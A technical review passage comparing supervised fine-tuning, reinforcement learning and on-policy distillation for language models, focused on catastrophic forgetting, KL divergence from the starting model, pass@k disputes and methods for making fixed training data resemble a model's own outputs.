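Fine-tuning on one task often damages a model's other abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with GRPO on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. GRPO learned the new tasks with almost no loss elsewhere, even without a KL penalty. The SFT models that reached similar scores lost other abilities.

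"RL's Razor" found that forgetting tracked the KL divergence from the starting model, D_KL(π₀ ‖ π_θ), measured on prompts from the new task. To test this thoroughly, the paper used a small network that labeled images of digits. Any even label was correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one, so the network could solve the task in many ways. Forgetting was measured on pictures of clothing, which the network had also learned to classify. A single curve predicting forgetting from KL divergence explained 96% of the variation across both reinforcement learning and SFT runs. Changes in the network's weights explained at most 58%. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

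On-policy training tends to keep this divergence small. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. Training it on only its correct responses gives a policy that uses A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time. The reverse KL from the starting policy is then log(1/0.4) = 0.92, the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. Training on demonstrations from an expert who only uses method B gives an equally accurate policy, but its reverse KL is log(1/0.1) = 2.30.

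If distance from the starting model is what matters, fixed data that stay close to that model should work as well as on-policy samples. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct labels closest to the starting network's predictions. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting as reinforcement learning did.

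It is still unclear why a shift on one task should damage others. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for scores between 0 and 1, the change in a model's average score is at most the average of √(2 D_KL(π_θ ‖ π₀)). This KL divergence is measured on prompts from the old tasks, not the new one. The bound is also uninformative once the divergence exceeds 0.5, because no score can change by more than 1.

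### Why samples from the starting model are not enough

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found in *Retaining by Doing* that SFT on a model's own correct answers, sampled only once, causes a lot of forgetting, although the reasoning above predicts little. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and number puzzles (Countdown), and measured the average drop in performance on other tasks. The table shows this drop in percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's correct responses.

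| New task | Gain with SFT | Loss elsewhere with SFT | Gain with REINFORCE | Loss elsewhere with REINFORCE | Gain with GRPO | Loss elsewhere with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

SFT on correct responses from the starting model also caused severe forgetting. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then scored lower on the new task. When Chen and colleagues drew new responses from the model at the start of every epoch, Qwen models forgot little or nothing and scored about as high as they did after SFT on the larger model's responses. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models on IFEval.

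Thinking Machines sampled responses from Qwen3-32B and trained the same model on them without filtering. The model got worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate. The expected first update is zero, but each batch differs slightly from the model's distribution, so training still changes the model.

The closest correct policy is a distribution over all the responses the model might give, whereas a fixed dataset contains only a few for each prompt. Training on that dataset for several passes fits the model to those few wordings and can move it well past the distribution they came from. New samples also have chance imbalances, but these differ each time, so they presumably partly cancel out. Distance may not fully explain the results, though, because Chen and colleagues report that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

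On-policy distillation can also restore abilities that a model lost in earlier fine-tuning. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of 70% company documents and 30% chat. Its score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. They then applied on-policy distillation on chat prompts only, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose to 41%.

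### A model as its own teacher

On-policy distillation normally needs a teacher that is better than the student. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model for both roles and make the teacher better by giving it an expert's answer along with the question. The student gets only the question. It generates a response, and training brings its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's.

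On a tool-use task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of problems without demonstrations and 100% with them in its prompt. Its responses with a demonstration were fairly close to its ordinary ones, with a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT on the same demonstrations. The method therefore trains the student on accurate responses that are close to what it already writes.

In three domains, self-distillation scored higher on the new task than SFT, without significant loss of earlier abilities. It also helped the model learn new facts. After training on questions about natural disasters in 2025, the model answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. It scored 98% on questions that used the same facts indirectly, compared with 80% after SFT. The researchers also tried SFT followed by distillation from the original model, as Thinking Machines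 had done, but this recovered only part of what SFT had erased.

Self-distillation depends on how well the model learns from an example in its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with SFT, while models with 7 and 14 billion parameters did better by four and seven points. Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took about four times as long. It also did not work well for teaching step-by-step reasoning to models that did not already reason that way. Some student models picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", even though they had been given no text to refer to.

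### Training on a mixture of earlier versions

Khan and colleagues introduced Trajectory-Mixed Supervision (TMS) in February 2026 to keep the benefit of training on the model's own text without sampling during the final training run. They first run ordinary SFT and save ten copies of the model along the way. Each copy writes a response to every prompt. They then go back to the starting model and train it on a mixture that is 75% these responses and 25% the original ones. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. ARC-C and HotpotQA measure abilities outside the training tasks.

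| Training | MATH | ARC-C | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 80.5 | 53.6 |
| SFT on a larger model's responses | 80.3 | 42.7 | 24.1 |
| SFT on the starting model's responses | 77.4 | 51.8 | 33.1 |
| SFT on the final SFT model's responses | 79.6 | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| GRPO | 81.5 | 80.2 | 53.1 |
| TMS | 81.1 | 79.2 | 51.7 |

The paper's title calls TMS "on-policy", but the dataset is complete before the final run begins, so the samples are fixed. The result therefore suggests that a fixed dataset can prevent most forgetting if its responses resemble what the model would write at various stages of training.

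It is less clear why the mixture works so much better than responses from either end of the SFT run. Responses from different stages may match the student as it changes. Variety may also help, since TMS's ten responses per prompt are harder to memorise. On MATH, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 74.0% of problems at least once in 100 attempts after TMS, compared with 66.0% after SFT, although their single-attempt scores were nearly equal. The main comparison doesn't separate the effects of variety and timing. TMS needs no reward model or checker of its own, but Khan and colleagues filtered the larger model's responses for correctness before the first run.

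### Own text, small movement or feedback on every token?

In on-policy distillation, unlike in SFT, the student trains on its own text, tends to stay closer to its starting point, and gets feedback on every token. A few experiments vary one of these factors while holding others fixed.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* provides the clearest test for performance on the new task. The same teacher, with demonstrations in its prompt, trained students in three ways. The first student imitated the teacher's responses through SFT, the second matched the teacher's probabilities on a fixed set of those responses, and the third matched them on its own responses. The first two did better than a student trained with SFT on the original demonstrations, so a teacher close to the student helps even when the text is fixed. The third did best. Since the second and third both got feedback from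 the teacher on every token, the difference between them must come from whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. The test covered only the tool-use task and did not measure forgetting.

Feedback on every token mainly makes training faster. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning, then distilled the result into a fresh copy of the same base model. Both runs were on-policy, but distillation, which gives feedback on every token, reached the teacher's level in under 10 updates, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. They estimate that distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute. The comparison favors distillation because the teacher already contained the solution that reinforcement learning had to find. Feedback on every token isn't needed to prevent forgetting, since models trained with GRPO or REINFORCE forget little with one reward per response.

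*RL's Razor* also tested whether penalising wrong responses explains why reinforcement learning forgets less. On science questions, reinforcement learning that used only correct responses (the filtered on-policy SFT described earlier) behaved much like GRPO, while SimPO, a relative of DPO that learns from fixed pairs of right and wrong responses, behaved much like SFT. This suggests that the source of the training text mattered more than the use of wrong responses.

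On-policy sampling is not necessary for preserving abilities, however. The specially chosen labels in the digit task and the mixed responses in TMS were both fixed, and both largely avoided the forgetting that ordinary SFT caused. The best available explanation for all these results is that the trained models stayed close to the starting model. Sampling from the current model is a dependable way to keep it close without knowing in advance which fixed responses would also work. The evidence is strongest in the digit task, where models with the same KL divergence from the starting model forgot about the same amount whatever the training method. The relationship is weaker in language models, and the exceptions that Chen and colleagues found suggest that another cause may also be involved.

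## When is a fixed dataset the better choice?

A model that trains only on its own text can learn only from the successes it produces. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, and a developer needs about 3/p attempts for a 95% chance of seeing one.

When a problem takes many steps, the model's chance p of solving it in one attempt can be tiny. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 40% of the time. It then completes the proof about once in 9,500 attempts. A developer who samples eight responses on each of 20 passes over the data has a 1.7% chance of seeing a success. If training on demonstrations, which show all ten steps, raises the success rate of each step to 70%, the model completes the proof about once in 35 attempts. That is often enough for the developer to switch to reinforcement learning.

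The 1/p rule treats each problem in isolation. Partial credit or progress on easier problems can bring the first success sooner, as in the addition experiments described earlier, but this doesn't always happen. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) cites a finding by Qu and others that a sizeable group of hard training problems gives reinforcement learning no signal.

Demonstrations also work without a checker. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is limited to tasks such as mathematics and competitive programming, whereas SFT needs only examples of good answers. But those examples have to come from a better source than the starting model. Responses stored from the starting model lack the successes that the model itself fails to produce, and reweighting the responses cannot add them. The earlier β log(1/P(S)) formula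 measures this shortfall.

### What pass@k can show

The case for demonstrations is strongest if reinforcement learning can't teach a model to do anything it couldn't already do. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k for a problem with success rate p.

In practice, the developer draws n responses, with n at least k, and counts c successes. The estimate is the fraction of the possible sets of k responses from these n that contain at least one success. This equals 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

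Pass@k can rank two models differently depending on k. Suppose a base model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and after reinforcement learning the rates are 90% and 0.1%.

| k | Base model, average pass@k | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Training has quadrupled ordinary accuracy, but the model has almost lost the ability to solve problem B. A large k reveals this because a problem then counts as solved even if the model rarely succeeds.

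When k is large, pass@k also counts problems solved by lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 64% of the problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Pass@k also cannot prove that a model is unable to solve a problem, since 1,024 failures in a row are compatible, at the 95% level, with any success rate up to 0.3%.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

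*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

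Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. The trained model's solutions were fairly probable under the base model, though this test covered only two problems. The lower variety of the trained model's answers explains part of its decline when many answers are sampled per problem, but it still trailed the base model when Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature to match the base model's entropy.

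A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did better than its base model at every k. This is good evidence that fixed data can add abilities, but weaker evidence about the limits of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 had itself gone through large-scale reinforcement learning, so the fixed dataset passed on some of what it had learned that way.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply that base models often reach right answers through wrong or incomplete reasoning. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer) are correct. An eight-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO stayed ahead of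 its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME for every number of attempts, k, up to 1,024. It showed little advantage on two easier benchmarks and none on Minerva.

Lucky guesses are a serious problem on the AIME, so the correction is reasonable there, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Yue and colleagues checked some of the base models' solutions by hand. Among the hardest GSM8K problems that the base model solved, 24 of 25 had at least one solution with correct reasoning. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. The judge in the reply may also favour trained models, because it marks down solutions that skip steps, and base models tend to write less orderly text.

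Wen and colleagues also prove that GRPO reinforces correct reasoning even though it rewards only answers. Suppose correct reasoning gives a right answer 90% of the time, flawed reasoning gives one 30% of the time, and 10% of responses use correct reasoning. The average reward is then 0.36, so correct reasoning scores 0.54 above average and flawed reasoning 0.06 below. But the model has to produce some correct reasoning before training can reinforce it, so the theorem is compatible with the view that reinforcement learning only concentrates probability on solutions the model can already produce.

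Other results suggest that the outcome depends on how the model is trained. Wen and colleagues cite work by Chen and others in which reinforcement learning raised pass@k up to k = 1,024 and kept its lead on a recent programming benchmark. HORA, described earlier, raised pass@1,024 above GRPO's just by giving hard problems more samples. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordering the training problems in a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. Yue and colleagues leave open whether longer training would change their result.

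The dispute matters less in practice than it might seem. A model that goes from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in two has gained a useful ability, even if it could technically solve the problem before. A developer needs to know whether sampling will find that first success in a practical number of attempts.

### Adding outside solutions to the model's own samples

LUFFY, a method from *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (2025), adds outside solutions to the model's own samples during reinforcement learning. This can help when all of the model's own responses to a problem fail, because those responses alone give no signal. If seven responses fail and the developer adds one correct outside solution, the average reward becomes 1/8, so the outside solution has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has −1/8. Later, when six of the model's seven responses succeed, the average is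 7/8 and the outside solution's advantage is only 1/8. The pressure to imitate the outside solution therefore weakens as the model improves.

LUFFY's training followed this pattern. The model's responses at first grew towards the length of the outside solutions, and its own samples became more important later. LUFFY's training reward increasingly exceeded that of ordinary on-policy training, and its entropy stayed higher throughout, but neither measures performance on new problems.

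### Giving less weight to tokens the student can't reach

DISCORD, introduced in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models* (May 2026), keeps the teacher's text but changes how much each token counts. It multiplies the SFT loss on token y_t by

π_θ(y_t) / (π_θ(y_t) + π_teacher(y_t)),

where both probabilities depend on the text so far and training treats the weight as a constant. If the student and teacher both give a token probability 0.8, the weight is 0.5. If the teacher gives it 0.8 and the student 0.01, the weight is about 0.01.

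The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, both Qwen2.5 models. GKD is the generalised knowledge distillation described earlier, in which the student trains on its own text.

| Training | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with a detailed reasoning prompt | 60.2 | 81.1 | – |
| SFT on the teacher's solutions | 58.0 | 83.5 | – |
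| SFT with DISCORD | 62.6 | 83.0 | 3.12 |
| GKD | 62.8 | 83.6 | 49.56 |

DISCORD nearly matched GKD on MATH-500 with about a sixteenth of the computation. But the student scored lower after ordinary SFT than with prompting alone, so more than a third of DISCORD's 4.6-point gain over SFT only made up for that loss.

DISCORD's weighting also works against the main reason for using a teacher. It gives very little weight to tokens that the student almost never generates, even though one of them may be the step the student is missing. The method should therefore suit students that already generate most of what the teacher would, and help less when the teacher's approach is entirely new to them.

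### Rewriting expert solutions in the model's own words

Another option is to keep the expert's content but change the wording to something the model might have written itself. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, build such a dataset in three steps:

1. Sample ten solutions to each problem from the model and keep a correct one, if there is any.
2. If all ten fail, show the model the expert's solution, ask it to solve the problem in its own way, and again keep a correct attempt out of ten.
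3. If those fail too, use the expert's solution unchanged.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 60% of the 48,006 training solutions came from the first step, 24% from the second and 16% from the third. Zhao and colleagues trained on this mixture with ordinary SFT and with DFT, which multiplies each token's loss by the model's current probability of that token. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

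| Model | Untrained | Loss | Expert solutions only | Rewritten mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.7 | SFT | 23.2 | 30.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.7 | DFT | 36.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.4 | SFT | 11.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.4 | DFT | 22.5 | 24.1 |

The Llama result with SFT is the most striking, since training on the same problems lowered accuracy with the expert's wording and raised it with the mixture. For Qwen with DFT, replacing the expert's solutions with only the model's unaided ones added 2.2 points, with only the guided ones added 1.8, and with both added 5.4. *Towards On-Policy SFT* uses a similar technique called Hinted Decoding and reports that, combined with a modified loss, it generalises about as well as DPO and SimPO.

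### Moving expert data towards the base model

A model that rewrites an expert's solution may still write things it would never write unaided. Projection sampling, a method from Karan and colleagues, corrects for this. It aims to sample from the base model's distribution restricted to responses equivalent to the expert's. In mathematics, those are solutions that draw on the expert's reasoning and reach the right answer. Filtering the base model's responses, as described earlier, would produce nearly the same distribution if the model succeeded often enough.

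To approximate the target, the method revises each solution repeatedly:

1. Cut the current solution at a random point.
2. Show the model the expert's solution and have it write a new ending.
3. Calculate how much more likely the new version is than the old one under the base model without the expert's solution, and divide by the same ratio for the model with the expert's solution in view.
4. Accept the new version if the result is at least 1. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the result.

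For example, suppose the base model assigns the new ending four times the probability of the old one, and the model with the expert's solution assigns it twice the probability. The result is 4/2 = 2, so the method accepts the change. If the base model instead assigns both endings the same probability, the result is 1/2 = 0.5, and the method accepts the change half the time. Karan and colleagues build each solution in blocks of 32 tokens and attempt ten revisions after adding each block.

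They then ran ordinary SFT on the revised solutions. The table gives accuracy on the new task and, for chemistry and medicine, average accuracy on five benchmarks that test earlier abilities. The chemistry and medicine experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the mathematics one used Qwen2.5-3B.

| Training | Chemistry | Earlier abilities | Medicine | Earlier abilities | Hard MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
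| None | 34.3 | 59.7 | 35.3 | 59.7 | 31.5 |
| SFT on expert solutions | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 | 24.3 |
| SFT on solutions rewritten once | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 | – |
| On-policy self-distillation | 61.8 | 56.8 | 46.6 | 50.1 | 26.7 |
| GRPO | – | – | – | – | 45.7 |
| SFT after projection sampling | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 | 49.5 |
| The same, then GRPO | – | – | – | – | 54.5 |

A fixed dataset beat on-policy training in chemistry and mathematics, with little forgetting in chemistry. In medicine, the repeated revisions were hardly better than a single rewrite, and self-distillation scored slightly higher on the new task.

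Karan and colleagues also report a much larger lead for projection sampling on MATH-500, where it scored 58.2% and GRPO scored 31.3%. That gap is probably misleading. MATH-500 includes easier problems than their hard test set, so the GRPO model should have scored higher on it than the 45.7% it scored on the hard set. Answer formatting or grading may explain part of the difference.

The method also raised pass@k. On the chemistry task, a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model trained this way stayed well ahead of its base model up to very large k. On some problems that the base model had never solved, the trained model succeeded more than half the time. The expert solutions came from GPT-5, so the fixed data appear to have supplied something that the smaller model's own samples had not.

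### How much computing do fixed samples save?

BOLT, the weighted form of SFT described earlier, provides the most direct comparison. Shu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with both methods.

| Benchmark | GRPO time | BOLT time | Reduction | GRPO accuracy | BOLT accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 45.35 hours | 6.79 hours | 85% | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| MATH | 55.68 hours | 13.79 hours | 75% | 61.4 | 62.0 |

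The BOLT times apparently leave out generating and scoring the samples, since Shu and colleagues attribute the saving to moving that work out of the training loop, where GRPO does it. If so, 85% and 75% are upper limits on the total saving. The sampling stage could take about 38 hours on GSM8K or 41 on MATH before BOLT became slower overall than GRPO. It probably takes much less, because BOLT samples its responses once and GRPO keeps generating new ones.

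Preparing a dataset can take more compute than it seems. By Karan and colleagues' formula, projection sampling generates about 269,000 tokens for each training solution of the maximum length. That is as much text as 145 complete responses, or 18 passes of GRPO with groups of eight. They describe this as a one-time step, which is fair if the developer trains on the data several times, but a single training run may save no compute.

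A fixed dataset saves more time when it is reused for several training runs. Suppose BOLT's sampling for GSM8K took 20 hours. Including that sampling, one training run would take 41% less time than GRPO, and five runs on the same samples would take 76% less time than five GRPO runs. Developers often need many such runs to compare learning rates or losses.

However, data prepared for one model may not suit another. When Karan and colleagues trained Qwen on solutions they had revised for Olmo, Qwen did worse than with any other method they tried. The original expert solutions are easier to share between models, but each model needs its own revised version.

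### Repeating and inspecting an experiment

Fixed data also make experiments easier to interpret. If two runs use the same stored responses and differ only in the loss, the data can't be the cause of any difference in their results. In on-policy training, a change to the loss soon changes the samples too. Shu and colleagues add that when responses involve live tools or changing environments, the developer may be unable to obtain the same reward again. Stored responses keep a record of the original interaction.

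A fixed dataset is the easiest to inspect before training, though long rounds also allow inspection. Karan and colleagues' chemistry dataset has 1,800 solutions, which a small team could check by hand. In Yue and colleagues' comparison of reinforcement learning algorithms, each update used 1,024 new responses, so two updates produced more responses to check than there are solutions in the chemistry dataset.

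Checking the reasoning in training solutions matters because flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. In a DAPO run by Wen and colleagues, the model reached near-perfect accuracy on most of the easier training problems after 180 steps, yet many of its correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning. A developer can remove such solutions from a fixed dataset once, but has to keep checking fresh samples throughout training.

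### Choosing between fixed, mixed and fresh samples

One test that takes little compute is to sample 64 responses to each of a few hundred problems before training. If the model's success rate on a problem is 5% or more, the 64 samples have at least a 96% chance of including a success. The share of problems with no success shows how much the model's own samples would leave out.

| Situation | Samples to prefer |
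|---|---|
| The model almost never succeeds, and good demonstrations exist | Fixed demonstrations first, rewritten in the model's own words if it can do so correctly |
| Nobody can score new responses reliably | Fixed demonstrations |
| New responses are slow, costly or impossible to repeat | Fixed samples, with their probabilities recorded for reweighting |
| The developer plans many runs with the same starting model | Fixed samples from that model or rewritten for it |
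| The model solves some problems but never succeeds on others | A mixture, with outside solutions for the problems it can't solve |
| The model often succeeds, sampling is cheap, and a reliable checker exists | Fresh samples |

The right choice can change during training. Outside data can help a model start producing some successful responses, after which its own samples become more useful, as they did for Zephyr in the preference experiments. In Karan and colleagues' mathematics experiment, GRPO scored 45.7% on the hard problems starting from the base model and 54.5% starting from the model trained on revised expert solutions. A developer could repeat the 64-response test after the first stage to check whether the model now solves enough problems at least once for fresh sampling to work.
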